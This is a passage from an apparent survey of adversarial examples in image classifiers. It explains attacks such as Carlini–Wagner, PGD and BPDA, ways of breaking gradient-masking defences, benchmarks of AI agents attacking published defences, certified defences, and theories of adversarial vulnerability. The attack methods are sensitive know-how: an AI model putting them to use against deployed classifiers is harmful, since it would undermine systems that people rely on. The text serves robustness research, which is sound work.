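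probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, the sum is over all classes, and T is a constant called the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at a temperature of 1, but 51% and 49% at a temperature of 100.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images. The new labels are probabilities, so a 7 that looks a little like a 1 might get the label 80% "7" and 20% "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same size on these labels at the same temperature, and lowers its temperature to 1 before using it. The softer labels were meant to stop the network from fitting its training images too closely and so remove its blind spots. In the original tests, attackers'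 success rate fell from 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner found that the attacks on defensive distillation had failed because the gradients they relied on had rounded to zero. To give confident answers at a temperature of 100, the distilled network has to learn logits about 100 times as large as usual. In their copy of the defence, the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. Once the temperature returns to 1, the top class leads by 500 where it would have led by 5 in an ordinary network, and the wrong class gets a probability of about 10^−217. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use cannot hold anything that small, so the probability rounds to zero and so does the gradient.

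The earlier attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax made the attack of Szegedy and colleagues work again. The same change did not help the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also designed a stronger attack, which became a standard test for new defences. It looks for a small change that makes the network choose a target class t:

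minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

where f(x′) = the larger of (highest logit of any other class − logit of t) and −κ

The two terms serve the same purposes as in the attack of Szegedy and colleagues. The main difference is that f uses the logits directly. If the highest other logit is 8 and the target's is 3, then f is 5, and it reaches 0 when the two logits are equal. In a distilled network those logits might be 800 and 300, so f would be 500, but it would still have a slope.

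The constant κ sets how far the target class's score must exceed the next-highest score before the attack stops trying to widen the gap. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary. A larger κ produces a more confident misclassification, which is more likely to transfer to another model.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" (2017) describes an attack that minimises the size of the change to an image plus a constant c times a function f, which falls as the classifier gets closer to the wrong answer the attacker wants. The paper compared seven choices of f on handwritten digits. The best found changes about a third as large as the worst, which was the ordinary training loss, the choice earlier researchers had recommended most often. The slope of that loss averaged about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the closest adversarial example.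 A value of c large enough to get the attack moving is therefore far too large soon afterwards, and the attack then moves towards the wrong answer without keeping the change small.

An attack must keep every pixel between 0 and 1, but cutting off values outside that range can leave it stuck at the edge. Carlini and Wagner avoided this by writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which always stays in range, and searching over w, which can be any number.

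The attack found adversarial examples for every test image, with or without distillation. The table shows the average L2 distance when the target class was random.

| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| Distilled | 2.2 | 0.60 |

Distillation forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. On Inception-v3, the classifier that mistook the printed turtle for a rifle, an L∞ version of the attack could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel's value.

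Carlini and Wagner then broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradient. They built high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network, and these fooled the distilled one too. They suggested that anyone proposing a defence should show that it stops this kind of transfer.

### Ten detectors

Some defences used a separate program to recognise and reject adversarial examples that the network could not classify correctly. Several groups reported statistical differences between adversarial and ordinary images, and built detectors that looked for those differences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors and got past all of them.

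An attacker who knows about a detector can treat "adversarial" as one more class. A ten-class classifier and its detector then form a single model with eleven classes, and the attacker searches for an image that the model puts in one of the nine wrong classes rather than the eleventh. The attacker only has to replace the objective f with a new one. The detectors relied on differences that turned out to be side effects of particular attacks, and an attack that tried to avoid those differences could do so.

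### How a defence can hide its gradient

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Gradient masking can also happen by accident, as it did with the neural network that at first resisted Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

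Rounding is a simple way to mask a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image, and the classifier's score for a wrong answer rises by 4 for each unit of brightness in one pixel. That pixel is 0.52, which rounds to 0.5. Moving it to 0.521 doesn't change the rounded value, so the measured slope is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can move it to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier then sees a change of 0.1, more than three times the attacker's budget, and the score rises by 0.4.

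To find such changes, the attacker runs the real defence, rounding included, to get the network's output, then calculates the gradient as if the rounding step passed its input through unchanged. The estimated slope is then 4 instead of 0, and it points the right way. Athalye and colleagues called this technique backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works for any step that has no useful slope, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that roughly approximates the step.

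Other defences mask the gradient with randomness, for example by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one size may not work for the next. The attacker can instead average the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye's group had done to get a turtle classified as a rifle from many angles. Schwinn and colleagues report that averaging and smooth stand-ins were enough to break most defences.

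Researchers can also detect masking without designing a new attack. An attack that runs for longer should do at least as well as a shorter one. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture, so if the model still seems robust, the attack is broken.

### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 most researchers knew that they should attack their own defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defences whose developers had generally tried adaptive attacks, and defeated them all. The developers had often made small changes to an existing attack without asking which part of the defence was making it fail.

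One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, in which each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any one point is of little use for predicting the loss nearby. An attacker can find a usable direction in which to change the image by measuring the loss at many nearby points and fitting an average slope.

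The measured robustness of k-winners-take-all networks depends heavily on the attack. RobustBench's standard attacks left one such network with a robust accuracy of 18.5%, and running some of them with more restarts lowered that to 7.4%. An adaptive attack left another with 0.16%, even though its developers had also trained it on adversarial examples, which brings ordinary networks of the same type to about 50%. The masked gradient had probably also weakened the attacks used in training, so the network never learned to resist strong ones.

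No single strategy worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion can be compatible with the remark in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that simple algorithms that need little compute break these defences far more reliably than any human could. Once the gradient is usable, a few lines of standard code are enough to break the defence, but someone first has to work out why the gradient is unusable and repair it.

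Such failures have continued. One popular defence uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add noise to each image and then remove it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of how researchers test robustness, describes work from 2025 showing that earlier tests of this defence had miscalculated its gradients and sampled too little of its randomness. With both errors fixed, the defence failed, even in versions that took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

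### Can AI agents break published defences?

In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break published defences, a task that had seemed impossible to automate. They gave agents a defence's code and 1,000 images, and asked for altered versions of the images within a fixed budget. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the original images.

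To find defences, the researchers filtered 612,495 papers with a naive Bayes classifier (the method used in early spam filters), then with a language model, and finally by hand. That left 211 suitable papers, but most of the code would not run, usually because it needed outdated software, so they ended up with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from an online course, with short, clean code written for teaching.

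The agent went through four steps: run the defended model, make it differentiable (so that it has a usable gradient), try the fast gradient sign method, and extend that to a multi-step attack. Here is how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with the 51 real defences.

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the model | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| One-step attack | 13 |
| Many-step attack | 11 |

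The agent got stuck most often on getting old research code to run. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in version 1 of TensorFlow, a software library, because they kept calling functions that version lacks. In one case the agent made up a gradient for an awkward step, using the sum of the pixels. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found a way to correct it, which is the defining part of an adaptive attack.

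The conference version, published in July 2025, has newer scores. Carlini and colleagues report the following shares of defences broken by individual agents and by several agents combined. The row for Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from the earlier version.

| Attacker | Simplified code | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
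| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 performed almost equally well on the simplified code, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences, so a test using only simplified code would not have shown most of the difference between them.

A successful attack on this benchmark does not prove that the original defence is worthless, because the researchers may have run a weaker version with poorly chosen settings. Published attacks on some of the defences might also have been in the models' training data, though giving the agent the attack paper made little difference.

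These scores almost certainly understate what agents can do in late 2026. *Claudini* (2026) describes a March experiment in which AI agents developed new white-box attacks on language models. The attacks outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was one of the two defences in the 2018 study that did not rely on masked gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it in 2014 with their one-step attack, and it reduced a maxout network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they tested the network only against one-step attacks.

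Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a robust model should achieve and then trained for that directly. The goal is

min over θ: E [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], taking the maximum over all x′ within distance ε of x

where θ stands for the network's weights. The part after the colon is the worst-case loss from the first section, and training looks for the weights that make it as small as possible.

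Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its budget.
2. Change every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has gone past the budget, move it back to the edge.
3. Repeat step 2 several times, recalculating the gradient each time.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

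Steps 1 to 3 make up an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). On CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 and took seven steps of 2 levels each. A pixel at level 100 in the original image must stay between 92 and 108. If its random starting point is 103 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the first two steps take it to 105 and 107. The third would take it to 109, so the attack sets it to 108.

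Training can ignore how the worst image would change as the weights change. A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin justifies this. Under suitable conditions, the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the slope of the loss on the worst image, held fixed, so training on that image reduces the worst-case loss. In practice, PGD finds a bad image, with no proof that it is the worst. Madry and colleagues started the attack from many random points and found that it nearly always ended with a similar loss, which suggests that much worse images are at least hard to find by following gradients.

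A network trained against a one-step attack can remain vulnerable to attacks that take more steps. When Madry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, it correctly classified 95.1% of one-step adversarial images, compared with 90.3% of ordinary images, but 0% of those produced by PGD, a multi-step attack. The network had learned to make the one-step attack produce images that were easy to classify, which is another form of gradient masking.

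Training with PGD takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each batch needs seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights. Later methods reduced this. RobustBench lists a 2020 network trained with a one-step attack from a random starting point. Its robust accuracy is 43.2%, close to the 44.0% of Madry's network, although it is smaller and less accurate on ordinary images.

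### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Adversarially trained classifiers also make more mistakes when nobody is attacking. (The next section covers the competing explanations.) Papers on these defences usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but seldom report how accurate an undefended model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates the difference for 186 models from RobustBench.

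The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 averaged 87.5% on ordinary images. The best undefended model scores 99.5%, 12 points higher, partly because many defended models use older network designs. When Bunzel compared the defended models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the gap was 7.6 points. He had to use an approximate match for more than half of the models, but the exact matches alone gave a gap of 7.9 points.

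The ten most robust models did better, averaging 93.7%. The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. The ten most robust models trailed the best undefended model by 21 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and by 13 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000, even though the ImageNet models only had to resist perturbations up to half as large.

Some developers combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one to recover part of the accuracy that robust classifiers lose on ordinary images. One such system, MixedNUTS, correctly classifies 95.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 69.7% under attack.

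Bunzel argues that a company might accept losing two points of accuracy to protect a model against attacks, but that losing ten could make the model unusable. A company that does not expect attacks has little reason to accept either loss.

### Scores on CIFAR-10, then and now

RobustBench tests most models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three follow gradients, and the fourth tries random changes to square patches of the image, which works even if the gradient is masked. According to Talluri, AutoAttack's developers used it to retest more than 50 defended models, and it lowered the robust accuracy of all but one, often by more than 10 points.

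The next table shows the best entry from each selected year on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, as of April 2026, for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

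The models near the top of the list all use some form of adversarial training. Four published defences at the bottom have robust accuracies below 2%, hardly better than no defence.

The 2024 model still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). An attacker can fool it on about one in five of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. It also makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary images as the best undefended classifier.

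Two other entries added a new component to earlier models and seemed to improve on them. In both cases, a better attack removed the whole gain.

| Added component | Original model | With the component, under AutoAttack | With the component, under a better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's activations, which also removes much of the gradient that an attack would follow. The better attack used BPDA to approximate the missing gradient. For the stable neural ODE, the attackers built adversarial examples on the original model and transferred them. These gains were much smaller than those claimed for defensive distillation, but they came from the same mistake. For this reason, RobustBench invites adaptive attacks and ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone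 has found.

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so developers now use image generators to make more. The best model of 2023 trained on 50 million synthetic images, and the best of 2024 on 300 million.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. The resulting formula predicts slow growth that levels off at about 90%, and Bartoldson and colleagues considered it impractical to get far beyond 74% through scaling alone.

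They also showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their model. People's accuracy also seemed to level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer looked like what their labels said. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a change of 8 brightness levels can make an already unclear animal look like a different one. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the test itself, but the best model would still trail people by about 16 points.

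A high score on this leaderboard also measures robustness to only one kind of change. MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds, including stretched images, altered colours and changes to file compression, each at 20 strengths. Talluri reports that the 16 models in the original study did worse than random guessing when the attacker could pick the most damaging attack.

### Randomised smoothing

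Every robust accuracy figure above is an upper limit that a better attack could lower. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input up to a given size can alter the output. The best-known certified defence for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ in every pixel. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get the winning answer, and p is more than half, then no change can alter the result if its L2 size is less than

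R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

A value Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the average exceeds a share p of a normal distribution. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof is based on the network that would be easiest to attack among those that get 99% of the noisy copies right. That network has a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path and makes all its mistakes on the far side. For 1% of the noisy copies to land beyond the boundary, it must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, a distance of 1.16. As the attacker moves the image towards the boundary, more of the copies cross it.

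| L2 size of the change | Distance left to the boundary | Noisy copies still correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 0 | 50% |

Randomized smoothing uses a network to classify many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. If the network's boundary between the right answer and the others is flat, the right answer keeps its majority until the image reaches that boundary. For any other network that starts with the same share of votes for the right answer, the same change would remove at most as many votes, so the guarantee holds for all of them. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it applies to networks of any size. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of test images against any change with an L2 size below 0.5.

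More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, so p falls. With σ = 0.5, the noise in a typical pixel is half the range from black to white. The network has to learn from similarly noisy images, which makes it less accurate.

The defender cannot classify every possible noisy copy and must estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, so certifying one image takes 100,000 runs of the network. Their estimate is cautious, with at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If 99,000 of the copies agree, the estimate is about 0.989 and the radius shrinks slightly, to 1.15. When the vote is too close, the method gives no guarantee.

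The guarantee is also only that the answer will stay the same, so if the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog by a wide margin, that wrong answer is guaranteed to stay the same too.

The certificate's largest limitation is how few kinds of change it covers. An L2 radius of 1.16 covers changing one number in the image from 0 to 1, but not two, which would be a distance of 1.41. Stickers on a stop sign and small rotations of most pictures fall far outside the radius. In a 224-by-224 colour image, even shifting every number by one brightness level gives an L2 distance of 1.52, so the certificate does not cover that change, although most people could not see it. On CIFAR-10, changing every number by the full 8/255 that the leaderboard allows gives a distance of 1.74.

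Other certified defences prove robustness to L∞ changes by tracking how far each signal in the network could move. Schwinn and colleagues note that most certification methods either fail to scale to large datasets or need a lot of extra computation. RobustBench includes one small network with this kind of L∞ proof. Its developers proved that it classifies at least 32.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under any attack within 8/255. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy to 32.6%, so its true accuracy under attack lies between those two figures. But the network classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly, and Madry's model, which has no such proof, reaches about the same accuracy under attack.

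## Competing explanations of adversarial examples, 2014–2026

Researchers still disagree about why a change too small to see can alter a network's answer. The explanations suggest different remedies, such as a less linear network, more data or a new training goal, and some suggest that no remedy will fully work.

### Excess linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are almost linear, so thousands of tiny changes to pixels add up. If near-linearity were the whole explanation, one long step along the gradient should do about as much damage as many short ones. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli object that attacks work much better when they recalculate the gradient after each step, so the gradient must change along the way.

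Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes a task where a linear classifier is robust but a fully trained deep network is not. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its classification of almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, so it lost its robustness by memorising wrong labels, which forces the score to change steeply between similar pictures.

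### The geometry of high dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise because the data has many dimensions. An image has one dimension for each value that describes it. They tested the idea on an artificial task with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3, where a classifier must determine which sphere a point lies on.

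A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it by moving each point along its own sphere, which kept the right answer the same. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found mistakes an average of 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors can be this rare and still be close to almost everything. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

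Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the function that also gives the radius in randomised smoothing. The errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a single cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies near the equator, and the same cap starts at a height of 0.10.

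| Error rate, 500 dimensions | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

Doubling the distance from its value at a 1% error rate would take about 6,000 times fewer errors.

The bound applies only to classifiers that make errors, and this task has a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues found it with a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training points, the network had no adversarial examples. With a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random tests, but its boundary was wrong along most axes and attacks succeeded. When they trained the network starting from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Training lowers the average loss, which very rare errors hardly affect. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes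 a different method, based on distances between points, that solves the same task almost perfectly under attack with a modest amount of data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result for images, treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. It concerns any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random member of that class is either misclassified already or within L2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

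1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here U measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 for a class spread evenly over the cube, and 10 for a class spread evenly over a tenth of it.

An ε of 10 amounts to about 7 brightness levels per value in a 224-by-224 colour picture, and it makes the term after the minus sign roughly U divided by 10^275. The theorem therefore guarantees adversarial examples for nearly every member of a class unless U approaches 10^275, but for real photographs U is almost certainly far larger. If each of the 150,528 values could use only half its range, U would already be 2^150,528, or about 10^45,000. Photographs of cats are much more constrained than that, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

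Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions does not necessarily make a classifier less robust. For example, copying every pixel into a two-by-two block quadruples the number of dimensions in an image, but a classifier that averages each block back into one pixel is exactly as robust to L∞ changes as it was on the smaller image.

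The theorem also covers every possible classifier, including a person sorting pictures by eye, yet a change of 7 brightness levels rarely alters a person's answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the result about spheres as a warning that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Too little data

The ellipsoid network became robust once it had enough data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robustness can require far more training examples than accuracy does. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe the paper's simplest case, in which there are two classes and d features, and each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a lot of random noise added.

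With 10,000 features and noise of standard deviation 5, a learner can use a single example as its list of weights. This classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels out. But an attacker can push every feature against its weight, which makes the noise add up. A change of 0.25 per feature then makes the classifier wrong about half the time. If the learner averages 100 examples, most of the noise disappears from the weights, and the attacker needs a change of almost 1 per feature for the same effect. In general, a learner with d features needs on the order of √d examples to be robust, though one is enough to be accurate.

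How much extra training data a classifier needs to become robust depends on the type of data and classifier. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. A classifier can round away small changes to these features before using them, which largely removes the need for extra data. Adding a rounding step to a neural network also reduced the data it needed to become robust on handwritten digits.

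Ordinary training has so far not produced a robust classifier, even with very large datasets, which suggests that lack of data is not the only problem. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP, which learned to match images with text from a massive collection, is still easy to fool. Extra images have clearly helped on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but developers combined them with adversarial training.

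### A trade-off with accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some tasks force a choice between accuracy and robustness, however much data there is. In their small model, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the right answer, say, 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each averaging only 0.03 in the direction of the right answer, with a standard deviation of 1.

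The average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it indicates the correct class 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier will rely on it. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03, making the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

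No other way of combining the features avoids this. After the attack, an input usually has a correct strong feature and misleading weak ones, so it looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the ordinary data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of them right. It will then get at least four-fifths of the matching attacked inputs wrong, and its robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%.

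The proof assumes a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. Photographs probably don't fit this assumption, because people identify them accurately from shapes and parts that small changes don't affect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar task where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the usual definition of robust error, which takes the worst loss near each image while keeping the label fixed. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and robust accuracy have risen since 2017, so the present gap is at least partly due to shortcomings in current methods.

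### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues argue that real photographs contain many patterns like the weak features in that model. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still correlates with it after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both robust and non-robust useful features, and an attacker can then alter the non-robust ones. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would pick up the same patterns.

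They tested the idea by training a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Take a training photograph of a dog, choose another class, such as "cat", and alter the photograph slightly until the network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do the same with the whole training set, train a new network on the results, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

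If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the original network, the new network should learn nothing about real cats. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

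In the last row, each class had one fixed replacement label, so every dog, for example, was relabeled "frog". A network that learned from what people see would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, was much more robust than one trained on the original images. This counts against any theory that adversarial examples come only from the network's design or the training method, because neither had changed.

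### The published replies

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the altered images also contained faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier that could use only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the randomly relabelled set, so some of the 63.3% may have come from such traces. It scored 6.8%, which is below chance, after training on the set with fixed replacements, so the 43.7% from that set is the better evidence for Ilyas and colleagues.

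*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and kept its wrong predictions as labels. A new network trained only on these images and labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them. On this reading, the new network in the original experiment had partly copied the old one.

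Nakkiran designed adversarial examples that fool only one network. At each step, the attack pushed the target network towards the wrong class while keeping ten similar networks on the correct class. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with fixed replacements.

| Attack used | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy of the new network on correct labels | Accuracy on the replacement labels |
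|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the correct classes from Nakkiran's examples. It learned to classify dogs as frogs, matching the training labels. Some adversarial examples are therefore just faults of one network. Even with ordinary PGD, the new network in this version learned more from the visible content than from the hidden patterns, which suggests that the strength of the original result depends on the type and size of the change to the images.

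In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers accept that such faults exist and claim only that fixing them would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They use Nakkiran's result to answer Wallace. Nakkiran's images are also labeled with a network's answers, but networks trained on them learn nothing about the correct classes, so copying cannot explain everything. These images also failed to transfer, as one would expect if shared patterns cause transfer.

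Later work has questioned how separate these patterns are from the ones people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but occur alongside recognisable ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the non-robust features were much less useful to models trained by other methods, such as learning without labels. These features may be more like shortcuts suited to one way of training than general facts about cats and dogs.

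### Features that share neurons

Two papers from 2025 attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The network gives each feature a direction, a particular combination of neuron activity, and lets the directions overlap. This works because few features are present in any one image, so the overlaps seldom cause trouble.

An attacker can exploit overlaps between feature directions. Suppose the "cat" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. Activating each of those features by 0.1 raises the "cat" reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although nothing in the picture has become more like a cat.

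Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 neurons. Networks that represented more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the number they represented. In a full-sized image classifier, images altered by a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as ordinary images did. Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in that classifier or measure it directly, so the causal evidence comes from the small networks.

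Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack on their small networks from the overlaps between classes. The changes that PGD found nearly matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

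They then tested image classifiers by narrowing the layer before the output. With two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the final layer is therefore enough to cause adversarial examples, but most of an ordinary classifier's weakness must come from somewhere else, possibly from overlaps in earlier layers, which these tests did not measure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes the same limit.

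### Classes that fill the space of images

Salvatore and colleagues look at everything a network would accept as a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio

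(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 3. Variances of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

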